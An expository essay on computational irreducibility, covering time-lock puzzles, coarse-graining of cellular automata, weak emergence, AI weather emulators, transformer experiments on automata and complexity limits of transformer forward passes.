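In 1999, Rivest published the LCS35 puzzle, which takes about 80 trillion squarings to solve without the factors of its modulus, N. He expected it to last until the 2030s. Someone who knew the factors would need only about 2,100 squarings: fewer than 50 to reduce the exponent and about 2,050 to raise 2 to the reduced power. But N has 2,048 binary digits, and the longest comparable number publicly factored by 2019 had 768, according to ScienceBlogs (2019).

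Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved LCS35 in 2019 without the factors. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* reports that the computation took three and a half years and finished 15 years earlier than expected. Fabrot used a single processor core, according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. He still had to do all 80 trillion squarings, at roughly 700,000 per second, and he finished early because each one took less time than Rivest had allowed for.

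A similar puzzle in a 2019 contest used a weaker N, which goulov and ice factored. They then used Euler's theorem to get the answer without the long computation, as they describe in *Time Capsule*. For LCS35, the belief that outsiders have no shortcut rests on two unproved assumptions: that factoring N is infeasible, and that no other method avoids the squarings. The evidence for both, as for the 3SUM hypothesis, is that people have searched for faster methods for a long time without finding any. A large enough quantum computer could factor N with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm.

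Time-lock puzzles also show that definitions based only on whether a fast program exists are incomplete. For the N used in LCS35, a program a few lines long that contains the factors p and q can quickly find the result of any number of squarings, so by those definitions the process is not irreducible. But only someone who knows the factors can write that program. For everyone else the process is, as far as anyone knows, irreducible in practice. To describe a forecaster's position, we therefore have to specify both what the forecaster knows and what machine they use.

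## Predicting large-scale behavior without the details

The difficulty of a forecast also depends on how much detail it must include. An engineer can work out the pressure in a gas tank without knowing the position of every molecule. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld used this point to dispute the idea that irreducible systems are beyond the reach of ordinary physics. They argued that this idea assumes a prediction must be infinitely precise. Scientists usually want only large-scale or statistical information, and most physical models are accurate only down to some level of detail.

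### When a coarse row follows its own rule

To test the objection, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse-grainings of the 256 elementary rules. A coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only some large-scale features. Theirs divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block with one coarse cell, whose color depends only on the pattern inside the block. The projection, P, is the function that turns patterns into colors. It must lose information, which means that at least two patterns get the same color.

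The coarse cells are useful for prediction only if they follow a rule of their own. Running the fine rule for N steps and then projecting must give the same result as projecting first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If f is the fine rule, g is the coarse rule and a is the starting row, the condition is

P(f^N(a)) = g(P(a)) for every a.

If the condition holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of coarse steps t, so P(f^(tN)(a)) = g^t(P(a)). The condition is easy to check. In N steps, a cell can affect only cells up to N away, so a block's new state depends only on that block and the two beside it. Checking every pattern of three adjacent blocks therefore shows whether the condition holds for all rows. When N is 2, there are 64 such patterns.

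Rule 128 is a simple example. A cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbors are black now, so after two steps it is black only if it and the two cells on each side were black at the start. Suppose the cells in three adjacent blocks of two are numbered 1 to 6. After two steps, cell 3 is black only if cells 1 to 5 were black, and cell 4 is black only if cells 2 to 6 were, so both are black only if all six cells were. Suppose also that P colors a coarse cell black when both cells in its block are black, and white otherwise. Then the middle coarse cell is black after two steps only if it and its two neighbors were black at the start, so the coarse rule is also rule 128.

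Most projections fail. For example, suppose P instead colors a coarse cell black if its block contains any black cell. Then 11 11 10 and 10 10 10 both project to three black coarse cells. After two steps of rule 128, the middle block is 10 in the first case and 00 in the second, so the coarse rule would have to map the same three black cells to both black and white.

A successful coarse-graining does not always provide a shortcut. The coarse row has N times fewer cells and needs N times fewer steps, so it takes N² times fewer updates, but this is only a constant factor. A larger saving requires a predictable coarse rule. Rule 128 is predictable because a cell is black after t steps exactly when it and the t cells on each side of it were black at the start.

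### What the count of 240 rules includes

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. They tried every projection onto two colors for blocks of up to four cells, and for some rules they used larger blocks or more colors.

A good example is rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. A cell turns black if it and both its neighbors are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbor is black. If we group the cells into blocks of three and count a block as black only when all its cells are black, rule 146 reduces to rule 128. This works because three adjacent black cells can only come from five adjacent black cells in the row before. Stretches of three or more black cells therefore shrink by one cell at each end per step, and no new ones form.

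The coarse forecast is exact, but it soon stops being informative. In a row of a million cells colored black or white by coin tosses, the longest black stretch will be about 20 cells. A block can still be black after twelve steps only if the starting row contains a black stretch of at least 27 cells. By then the coarse row is almost certainly all white, while the underlying cells continue to change in a complicated way.

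The total of 240 also doesn't show whether complicated rules have informative large-scale behavior. For 226 of the 256 rules, some pattern of cells can appear only in the starting row, because no row leads to it. We can use blocks of the same length as that pattern, and color blocks with the pattern black and all others white. The coarse row is then entirely white from the first coarse step onward, so the condition holds with rule 0, which turns every cell white, as the coarse rule. The other 14 rules in the total only copy, add or reverse cells, and already have shortcuts.

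The 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left and right or black and white. None of them can reduce to rule 0, because every pattern has a predecessor under these rules. For rule 30, we can construct a predecessor by choosing two adjacent cells freely and working leftward, since some choice of left neighbor always gives the required color. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect they failed on these rules because they lacked computing power, not for any deeper reason.

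Yet rule 30 also allows an accurate large-scale prediction of a different kind. If coin tosses determine the colors of the starting row, every later row also has the statistics of coin tosses, so about half the cells in a long stretch of row one million will be black. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition excludes this kind of prediction because the condition must hold exactly for every starting row, whereas physicists usually accept approximations and exceptions.

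### A faster search

There are 2^(2^N) ways to color the patterns of an N-cell block black or white, which is 65,536 for blocks of four cells and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven, far too many to try one by one. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided checking most of them by coloring one pattern at a time and abandoning a partial coloring as soon as it broke the condition.

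For example, suppose we want to reduce rule 196 to rule 192 with blocks of two cells, and have colored the block 00 white and the block 01 black. Under rule 196, the middle block of 00 01 00 is still 01 after two steps, so its coarse cell should be black. But projecting first gives white, black, white, and rule 192 turns the middle cell white. The search can therefore skip every projection that makes these two choices. With blocks of four cells, this method needed about 80 million comparisons instead of 16.7 billion.

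On an ordinary laptop, Song and Grochow searched for every reduction of one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 that were missing from the earlier map, all with blocks of five or six cells and none with blocks of seven. All of them lead to very simple rules:

| Coarse rule | What it does | New reductions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 255 | Turns every cell white, or every cell black | 32 |
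| 204 | Leaves every cell unchanged | 12 |
| 51 | Reverses every cell | 4 |
| 128 or 254 | Shrinks black regions, or white ones | 4 |
| 170 or 240 | Moves the whole row one cell left or right | 4 |

More than half of the new results thus concern patterns that stop appearing. Twenty rules still had no reduction to an elementary rule: the 16 above and rules 37, 91, 164 and 218. Each of the last four has a pattern that no row leads to, so a large enough block will reduce it to rule 0. Blocks of seven cells gave no new results, but blocks of eight or more might. Song and Grochow leave open how to prove that one rule never reduces to another.

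### Two ways to coarse-grain rule 110

Israeli and Goldenfeld emphasized rule 110 because it is universal. They reduced it to rule 0 with blocks of five cells by tracking the pattern 01010. The pattern 010 can only come from 11100 in the previous row. Since 01010 contains two copies of 010, two cells apart, producing it would require a single cell in the previous row to be both 0 and 1. So 01010 never appears after the starting row.

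This prediction about a universal system is correct arbitrarily far ahead. But it is the same for every starting row and gives no information about what rule 110 will compute. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves call it trivial.

Their other coarse-graining of rule 110 has the opposite problem. Blocks of six cells have 64 possible patterns, and two of these can share a symbol because exchanging them makes no difference to the row six steps later, so the coarse rule has 63 states. Since it discards only differences that have no later effect, a row of coarse symbols determines the exact row of rule 110 six steps later. Any shortcut for the coarse rule would therefore give a shortcut for rule 110, so predicting the coarse rule is P-complete too. Larger blocks allow more merging. With blocks of twelve cells, 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns become unnecessary, but the discarded differences still have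 no later effect.

A coarse-graining that turns a complicated rule into a simple one has to discard details that affect the future. In rule 146, for example, changing one cell can alter the exact pattern over an ever wider area without changing the black blocks. The best example for a universal system is a 14-color automaton designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to a four-color rule that leaves every cell unchanged and records three kinds of lasting structure. But first they filled in the parts of the automaton's rule table that Albert and Culik had left open, choosing entries that leave a cell unchanged.

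### Pockets of reducibility

According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, Wolfram writes in his book that many irreducible systems contain pockets of reducibility, meaning aspects that we can predict even though we cannot predict the whole. The stripes on the left side of rule 30's pattern are an example. Knowing their period may be enough to find the color of a cell deep inside them, without computing the jumble to the right.

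Wolfram calls these shortcuts "superficial reducibility" when they reduce the work only to a limited extent. Using the stripes to compute rule 30's center column, for instance, reduces the work by only a fixed share. Israeli and Goldenfeld complain that nobody has defined the difference between superficial and true reducibility. A reasonable definition would call reducibility superficial if the speedup is limited to a constant factor, and true if the speedup grows without limit.

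Rule 110 also allows a shortcut of this kind. After a few steps, many block patterns can no longer occur, so a table for jumping several steps at once can leave them out. For blocks of 21 cells, the shortened table is about 3% of its full size. Israeli and Goldenfeld suggest that the shortcut would not be "superficial" if the share of missing patterns approached 100% as the blocks grew.

But that share must approach 100%, because 01010 never occurs. If we cut a block of 5k cells into k pieces of five, none of the pieces can be 01010, so at most (31/32)^k of all patterns can occur. This fraction tends to zero as k grows, but the corresponding number of patterns, 31^k, still grows exponentially. A table can therefore omit nearly all patterns and still be far too large to use.

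### Must large blocks behave simply?

Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that nearly every cellular automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. The rule for blocks of ten black or white cells has a table with 2³⁰ entries, or about a billion, but the eight entries of the original rule determine them all. The table is therefore extremely regular, with a Kolmogorov complexity that is tiny compared with its length. They conjecture that, because of this regularity, some projection is likely to produce a coarse-graining.

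They have no proof, but they ran several experiments. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules reduce to a two-color rule. Among four-color rules chosen at random, only about one in 16 million does. They also generated random rules from short descriptions and found that the shorter the description, the more often some projection worked, with the success rate approaching 100%.

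In its weakest form, the conclusion is true for an uninteresting reason. If some colors occur more often than others in a rule's table, there is always a pattern the rule cannot produce, so the rule reduces to rule 0. With many colors, nearly all tables are uneven in this way. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried to exclude such cases by allowing only projections that color exactly half the patterns black, and the success rate again approached 100%. However, a rule that never produces half of its patterns still passes this test.

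Their interpretation that the rule "does not contain enough information to be complex at large scales" cannot be true of every large-scale feature, because a rule that contains little information can still take a lot of work to follow. Rule 110 has only eight entries, but from a suitable starting row its moving structures can carry out any computation, including ones with no known shortcut.

Whether a coarse-graining is useful depends on which features it preserves. Physicists normally choose a quantity they care about, such as density, then ask whether it follows a simple law. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every projection they could and accepted whatever satisfied the condition. The two approaches occasionally agree, as with Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. When cells are grouped in blocks of two, the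 number of cars in each block follows its own three-color rule, which shows empty road in white, traffic jams in black and mostly free-flowing traffic in gray. This would be useful to a traffic planner, whereas knowing that 01010 will not appear has no obvious use.

### Weak emergence

Philosophers use "emergence" for features of a whole that depend on its parts but also seem independent of them, such as the life of an organism made of molecules. In some versions, the whole has causal powers that its parts cannot explain. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau proposed a more modest version, in which a large-scale feature is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule for the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, "but only by simulation."

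Bedau's main example comes from Conway's Game of Life, where a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five live cells, spreads irregularly and stops growing after 1,103 steps. Bedau counts the fact that it stops growing as weakly emergent because, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

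The example fits awkwardly with definitions of irreducibility that compare how running times grow, because a single starting pattern has no growth rate.

A more common objection is that "only by simulation" describes our methods, not the world. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Wilson argued in 2013 that the definition can only concern what we know, because it depends so heavily on what we cannot derive. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) illustrates the worry with a pendulum. Before trigonometry was invented, people could arguably find a pendulum's position only by following its motion. A similar discovery might one day let us find the position of the ball in a pinball machine without following its motion.

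Bedau had anticipated this by defining weak emergence in terms of which derivations exist, whether or not anybody has found them. Even an imaginary being that calculated flawlessly and at enormous speed would have to simulate a system to derive its weakly emergent features. If someone found a shortcut for deriving a feature thought to be weakly emergent, that would show it had never been so. Bedau explicitly identifies weak emergence with Wolfram's computational irreducibility in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*. In *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008), he adds that weak emergence consists in a complex pattern of causes that exists in nature independently of any mind.

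Zwirn defends a similar view but separates irreducibility from surprise. Langton's ant might not surprise a being that could run thousands of steps in its head, but the ant's path would still be irreducible. Zwirn therefore treats irreducibility as the objective part of emergence and surprise as dependent on the observer.

This defense works only if there is no shortcut for predicting those features. Bedau admits that there is generally no proof of this and relies on empirical support. Claims of weak emergence are therefore about as secure as the claim that rule 30 is irreducible, and a new algorithm could overturn any of them.

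### Does irreducibility make emergence objective?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that the defense fails even if irreducible processes exist. Irreducibility, he says, rules out only predictions that cover all cases, extend over infinite time or have infinite precision, and no scientific forecast meets those standards. Forecasts can be more or less accurate. The Brier score, for example, measures the squared error of a forecaster's stated probabilities, from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Someone who is right on 60% of days scores 0.48 if they claim 60% confidence and 0.66 if they claim 90%.

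He argues from this that if emergence means that perfect prediction is impossible without simulation, everything in nature is emergent and the word is useless. If it means that even good prediction is impossible, irreducibility does not guarantee emergence, because an approximate or coarse-grained forecast may still succeed.

He is right that an irreducible process can have predictable features, but he overstates how far this goes. He takes Israeli and Goldenfeld's results to mean that irreducibility disappears once we look at a cellular automaton coarsely. If rule 110 is irreducible, its 63-state version is a counterexample, because predicting that version is as hard as predicting rule 110. The limit on prediction also applies in finite time, since the time hierarchy argument's bound on general predictors holds for particular programs and finite numbers of steps.

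Coarse questions can also be as hard as exact ones. In the Game of Life, one can build a computer whose output switches on a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting small moving patterns. Whether the number of live cells grows forever is a very coarse question, but answering it then requires finding out what the computer does. Some questions have no coarser version, such as whether a cell in rule 30's center column is black or white. A forecaster who always gives each color a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.5, and nobody knows a quick method that does noticeably better for distant cells.

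Coarse-graining shows that we have to apply the definition to each feature of a system separately, because some features can require simulation when others in the same system do not. Bedau's definition allows for this, since it defines emergence for a particular feature, but his remark that complex systems are irreducible obscures this.

It also matters whether we have derived a large-scale regularity or only observed it. Bedau describes a variant of the Game of Life in which live cells survive only with exactly three live neighbors. In his experiments, every starting pattern soon collapsed into a few still or blinking pieces. He nevertheless calls the absence of endless growth weakly emergent, because people learned of it from simulations rather than deriving it from the rule. Here he seems to confuse the derivations that exist with the ones people have found. If a short proof exists, the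 feature was never weakly emergent by his own standard. A successful coarse-graining with a predictable coarse rule provides such a proof, because a finite check of the rule table shows that the coarse-graining holds for every starting pattern.

Another philosopher, Philippe Huneman, gives coarse-graining nearly the opposite role. According to Tabatabaei Ghomi, Huneman holds that interesting cases of emergence combine an irreducible process at the small scale with stable regularities at the large scale. Tabatabaei Ghomi objects that someone would have to decide how much coarse-graining to allow. He also discusses Paul Hovda's proposal to measure emergence by the amount of simulation a feature needs, and objects that this amount depends on the formal language and on what counts as a step. That is true, but switching between ordinary models of computing changes a running time by at most a modest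 power, so it could not make an exponentially long computation short.

The black blocks of rule 146 should not count as emergent on Bedau's view, because checking 512 cases is enough to predict them arbitrarily far ahead. They are still a candidate for emergence on Huneman's view, provided that the disorderly pattern beneath them is irreducible.

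## Trained models as substitutes for simulation

Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for coarse rules by trying one projection after another. Machine learning is another way to search for shortcuts. An emulator is a model trained on a system's output or records that predicts the system with less computation than a detailed simulation needs. It can work even if nobody understands why. The best-known emulators forecast the weather, and some are now more accurate than the physics-based models that forecasters have relied on for decades.

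### From minutes to hours per step

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each. It uses these values to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move over the next few minutes, updates every box, and repeats the process. Longer steps would make the calculation inaccurate or unstable, because conditions in a box change while the air is moving. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs its model in steps of about seven and a half minutes on a 9 km grid, so a 15-day forecast needs nearly 3,000 steps.

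ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a model trained on past weather, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, and reaches day 15 in 60 steps. Google DeepMind's GenCast takes 12-hour steps.

Since July 2025, ECMWF has run an ensemble version of AIFS beside its physics-based ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). An ensemble is a set of forecasts, here 51, that differ slightly to show the range of possible weather. ECMWF reported gains of up to 20% over the physics-based ensemble for measures such as surface temperature. Its comparison also showed that the new ensemble did worse high in the atmosphere, for example on temperature at a pressure of 100 hPa, about 16 km up. Haiden (2026) found that the AIFS ensemble's five-day forecasts in winter typically had 10–20% fewer large temperature errors outside the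 tropics than the physics-based ensemble's, though they were not always better over Europe.

The margins are similar for Google's models. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, using a score that compares the whole range of predicted temperatures with what happened. Three days ahead, GenCast improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 17%, and the newer WeatherNext 2 by 25%. Such models produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, whereas the physics-based ensemble needs a supercomputer. ECMWF is piloting a package that runs AI forecasts on "desktop-like machines" (*Forecast-in-a-Box*, 2026).

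### Record heat

Wessel and colleagues tested whether trained models fail on weather more extreme than anything in their training data. They used heat records, meaning temperatures above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the trained model WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast, another trained model.

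But a standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%. Much of the problem was therefore that its range of forecasts was too narrow, which is easy to fix without a neural network. The corrected ensemble, however, predicted about 40% more records than occurred, while WeatherNext 2 predicted almost exactly the right number. A record for one place may be ordinary weather somewhere else, so the test does not show how the models would handle heat that is new everywhere.

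Other studies have found that AI models do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to the choice of score. It compares three AI models that issue a single forecast with ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based run. The physics-based run tended to do best on scores that counted only the occasions when a record occurred. Those scores don't penalize false alarms, so they reward a model for predicting extremes too often. The AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms.

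The way the AI models were trained can explain why they predicted too few records. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 40°C and an 80% chance of 30°C. A model trained to minimize squared error should forecast the average, 32°C, although that temperature will not occur. A physics-based run simulates one possible outcome, so it will sometimes forecast 40°C. *Can We Trust Evaluations* found that the differences in score came mainly from this kind of miscalibration, rather than from a poorer ability to identify when a record was likely. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected for miscalibration and found that two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings.

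Biegert and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models persistently underestimated the intensity and peak winds of cyclones. This may be partly because strong winds often occupy a small area, which a coarse grid averages with its calmer surroundings.

### Where the savings come from

Trained weather models need less computing than physics-based ones because they take fewer steps, each step takes less computing, and they leave out detail. One six-hour step of AIFS, for example, covers the same time as 48 steps of the physics-based model. Each step takes less computing because a network mostly multiplies matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly, while a physical model has to calculate clouds, radiation and turbulence.

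The AIFS ensemble represents the atmosphere in less detail than the physics-based model. Its grid spacing is 31 km rather than 9 km, so it has about one-twelfth as many columns of air, and it started with 13 atmospheric levels rather than 137. Using a 31 km grid would also cut a physics-based model's work roughly fortyfold, because it would have fewer columns and could take time steps about three times as long, but it would become less accurate. A trained model is more accurate than a physics-based model on the same coarse grid, presumably because it has learned the typical effects of the details it leaves out.

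None of these savings is a shortcut under the definitions that compare growth rates. A 30-day forecast still takes AIFS twice as many steps as a 15-day one, and each step needs the result of the one before. The model reduces the computation by a constant factor, however large. That is extremely useful to forecasters, but it doesn't show whether the atmosphere is irreducible.

### What the models owe to simulation

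The training data also come partly from simulation. Weather stations, satellites and aircraft do not measure every box of the atmosphere, so ECMWF estimates its full state by combining the observations with a short forecast from the physics-based model (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). ECMWF first trained the second version of the AIFS ensemble on such estimates for 1979–2022, then adjusted it on more recent ones. Each new forecast also starts from such an estimate.

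This dependence became clear when ECMWF upgraded the physics-based model in 2026. The first version of AIFS had been trained on the old estimates. When it started from the new ones, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%, according to *Implementation of AIFS v2* by Clare, Hahner and colleagues. Further training on the new estimates removed nearly all of the increase. The dependence may not be permanent, since ECMWF is also testing a model that forecasts directly from observations.

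Chaos limits trained models as well as simulations, because both start from the same imperfect measurements. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system of three variables. They gave a language model the starting state to 10 binary digits per variable and had it predict the state 30 Lyapunov times later. A Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7, so 10 binary digits stop being useful for prediction after about seven Lyapunov times. The model did practically no better than one that had not seen the starting state, but it did learn how often the system visits each region.

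Long-range weather forecasts have a similar purpose. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF introduced a trained model that makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (ECMWF, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026). At that range, a forecast can usefully predict average conditions, such as an unusually warm week, but not the weather at noon on a particular day.

### Networks that skip steps of an automaton

Cellular automata are a cleaner test of whether training can find shortcuts. The starting row is known exactly, the simulation has no error, and a network that must predict every cell cannot reduce its computation by leaving out detail.

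Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the state of a ring of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The networks received only the starting row and had to produce the final one, without the rows between. They compared three elementary rules and tried networks of many sizes.

Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color, so after 48 steps the colors have reversed an even number of times and the row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this simple shortcut quickly. They improved slowly with training on rule 54, which produces moving structures that collide, and made no progress on rule 30.

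Finzi and colleagues successfully trained the networks to predict rule 30 over shorter jumps, four steps ahead on 32 cells and also eight steps ahead. Longer jumps are harder because each cell's final color can depend on more starting cells: 17 for eight steps, and the whole ring for 48. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) reports that, with a different training method, 96 examples were enough to learn one step of rule 30 on 16 cells, but two steps were harder.

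Accuracy also falls quickly with the number of steps predicted when the network has to infer the rule. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), each network received ten successive rows from an automaton whose rule was not in its training data, and then predicted a later row of 20 cells. The rule was random and determined each cell's next state from five cells. A network with four layers predicted the whole row correctly 95% of the time for one step ahead, 40% for two, and less than 25% for three or four. Networks trained to write out each intermediate row had nearly perfect accuracy up to four steps ahead.

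An earlier study, *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), reported about 75% accuracy for two and three steps ahead, but it counted individual cells, and guessing gets about half of those right on a random-looking row. Even high accuracy per cell can leave errors in many sequences. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) calculates that if a network gets 99.9% of cells right and its errors are independent, about two in five of its predicted sequences will contain a mistake.

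In both studies of unfamiliar rules, then, networks did better by simulating one step at a time than by jumping ahead.

### Structure that a limited observer can extract

Finzi and colleagues use their automaton experiments to illustrate a new measure, epiplexity. It is meant to capture how much structure an observer with limited computing time can find in data. The definition considers every program P that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and chooses the one that minimizes

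|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data X with the program's help. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how unpredictable the data remain.

Suppose an observer has too little time to run the 48 steps. For rule 15, a short program that shifts the row predicts everything, so both terms are small. For rule 30, the best available program might give each color a 50% chance. That program is also short, but it leaves about 64 bits to specify for each row. For rule 54, a longer program could list the moving structures and what happens when they collide, which would leave fewer bits to specify.

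Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers used trained networks instead. A simple way to estimate the length of a network's program is to plot its prediction error during training and measure the area between the curve and its final level. If the error never falls, as with rule 30, the area is close to zero. A more rigorous method trains a second network on the output of the first. The simple method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank data similarly.

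| Rule | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast | Low | Low |
| 54 | Slow but continued | High | Medium |
| 30 | None | Low | High |

The values for rule 30 reflect the networks more than the rule itself. Running 48 steps on 64 cells takes 3,072 updates. The test data contained 100 million final cells, or about 1.6 million rows, so a simulation could have produced all of them in about 5 billion updates. The smallest network has roughly 3,000 weights and needs about 600 billion operations to predict the same rows, not counting training. A short program that runs rule 30 therefore fits easily within the time limit and predicts every cell exactly, so by the definition both terms should be small. The measured values differ because the researchers searched only among networks that predict the final row without computing the steps in between.

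The same calculation shows that even the networks that learned rule 15 used far more computation than simulation does, although the pattern they had learned would allow a shortcut.

In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict rule 54's row 64 steps ahead directly, and let others simulate by training them to write out the row after every four steps. With little computing power, the direct predictors did better, and their epiplexity rose as they learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of computing power, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the epiplexity of these networks dropped. The researchers think they had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. If so, knowledge of moving structures substituted for simulation only when the networks had too little computing power to simulate.

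### What a failed search shows

If a network learns to skip steps with less computation than simulation takes, a shortcut exists for the cases tested. This result does not show how the computation grows with the number of steps, since predicting a million steps might require a far larger network. A failure is harder to interpret because training can miss shortcuts that exist.

In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) found that rules that are easier to predict can be harder to learn. They trained small transformers to generate the next eight rows of a 20-cell ring, one row after another. The networks learned rule 110 easily, although predicting it is P-complete. The networks had more difficulty with rule 90, which has the digit-comparison shortcut. They rarely learned to predict new rows of rule 150, which makes a cell black if an odd number of the three cells above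 it are black.

So and colleagues explain this by how much a network can learn from part of the input. Under rule 110, five of the eight patterns produce a black cell, so guessing black is better than chance, and using one of the three cells helps a little more. Training can build on these small improvements. Under rule 90, predicting better than chance requires both neighbors, and under rule 150 it requires all three cells. To test this explanation, the researchers trained networks on rule 90 with starting rows that had 13 to 15 black cells out of 20, which makes partial information useful. With large training sets, these networks needed far fewer updates to learn the rule, even though they were tested on ordinary rows.

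These networks did not skip any steps, but the same obstacle would affect one that did. Rule 150 on the 64-cell ring that Finzi and colleagues used is an example. After two steps, a cell is black if an odd number of these three cells started black: the cell itself and the cells two places to its left and right. That distance doubles each time the number of steps doubles, so after 32 steps it is 32 places. On a 64-cell ring, the cells 32 places to the left and right are the same cell, which counts twice and cancels out, so the row returns to its starting state. Predicting 48 steps is therefore the same as predicting 16, and each final color depends on just three starting cells.

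A program that tried all 41,664 sets of three cells would find the right set from a few dozen examples. But for random starting rows, no single cell or pair of cells gives any information about the answer, and training went poorly in this same situation. A network might well make no progress on this task, and its learning curve would then look like the one for rule 30.

The experiment with rule 30 needs a comparison of this kind. Rule 15 is too easy for this, since each final color depends on a single starting cell. If the same networks could learn to use the three cells for rule 150, their failure on rule 30 would be some evidence that rule 30 has no similarly simple shortcut. Without that check, the failure mainly shows that this kind of training did not find one.

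## Whether a neural network's computation can be shortened

The previous section treated neural networks as predictors of other processes, but a network is also a process whose output someone may want to predict without running it. How much a shortcut could save depends partly on how many steps the network must perform in sequence.

### Counting the serial steps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it runs the text so far through a fixed series of layers, each of which depends on the output of the layer before. This run is called a forward pass. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and begins another pass, which depends on that token. The number of serial steps is therefore the number of layers times the number of tokens written. A model with 100 layers takes a million serial steps to write 10,000 tokens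 of reasoning.

Reading a text takes far fewer serial steps than writing it, because a model that is reading already has all the tokens and can process them in parallel. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 96 layers and a text of 32,768 tokens. Processing the finished text during training takes 96 steps, whereas writing it takes 3,145,728. Checking a text is therefore also much quicker than writing it. If a model always chooses its most probable token, anyone with a copy of the model and the transcript can confirm every token in a single forward pass.

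An AI agent also exchanges messages with tools and other systems, such as a program it writes and runs. The agent has to wait for the result, so the tool's serial steps add to its own and can easily outnumber them. A processor core carries out billions of instructions per second, so a program that runs for one second may take a thousand times as many steps as the million above. Anyone predicting such an agent also has to predict the tools, and sometimes the people, it deals with.

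### What one forward pass can compute

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot take more serial steps when a problem gets longer. Theorists describe this limit with a class of circuits called TC⁰, which have a fixed number of layers however long the input is. The number of gates grows only polynomially with the input's length. Gates can take any number of inputs, and some are majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

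Several theorists have proved that if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, its forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any real network uses.

One problem that probably lies outside TC⁰ is tracking shuffled cups. Suppose we have a list of n shuffles of five cups and want to know where each cup ends up. Following the shuffles one at a time takes n steps. But two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so we can combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which handles 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds. The only known methods that need the same number of rounds for every n use exponentially large circuits. *Let Me Think!* (2025) also gives the example of deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Researchers generally assume that neither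 problem is in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

Written reasoning removes the limit, because every new token brings another forward pass and can also record an intermediate result. A model that writes down the positions of the cups after each shuffle only has to apply one shuffle at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from different amounts of such reasoning. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects their results and later ones, which use slightly different idealized versions of the network:

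| Tokens of reasoning for an input of length n | Problems that the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | All that take about n steps, and none that need more than about n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly those in P |
| Unlimited | All that a Turing machine can solve |

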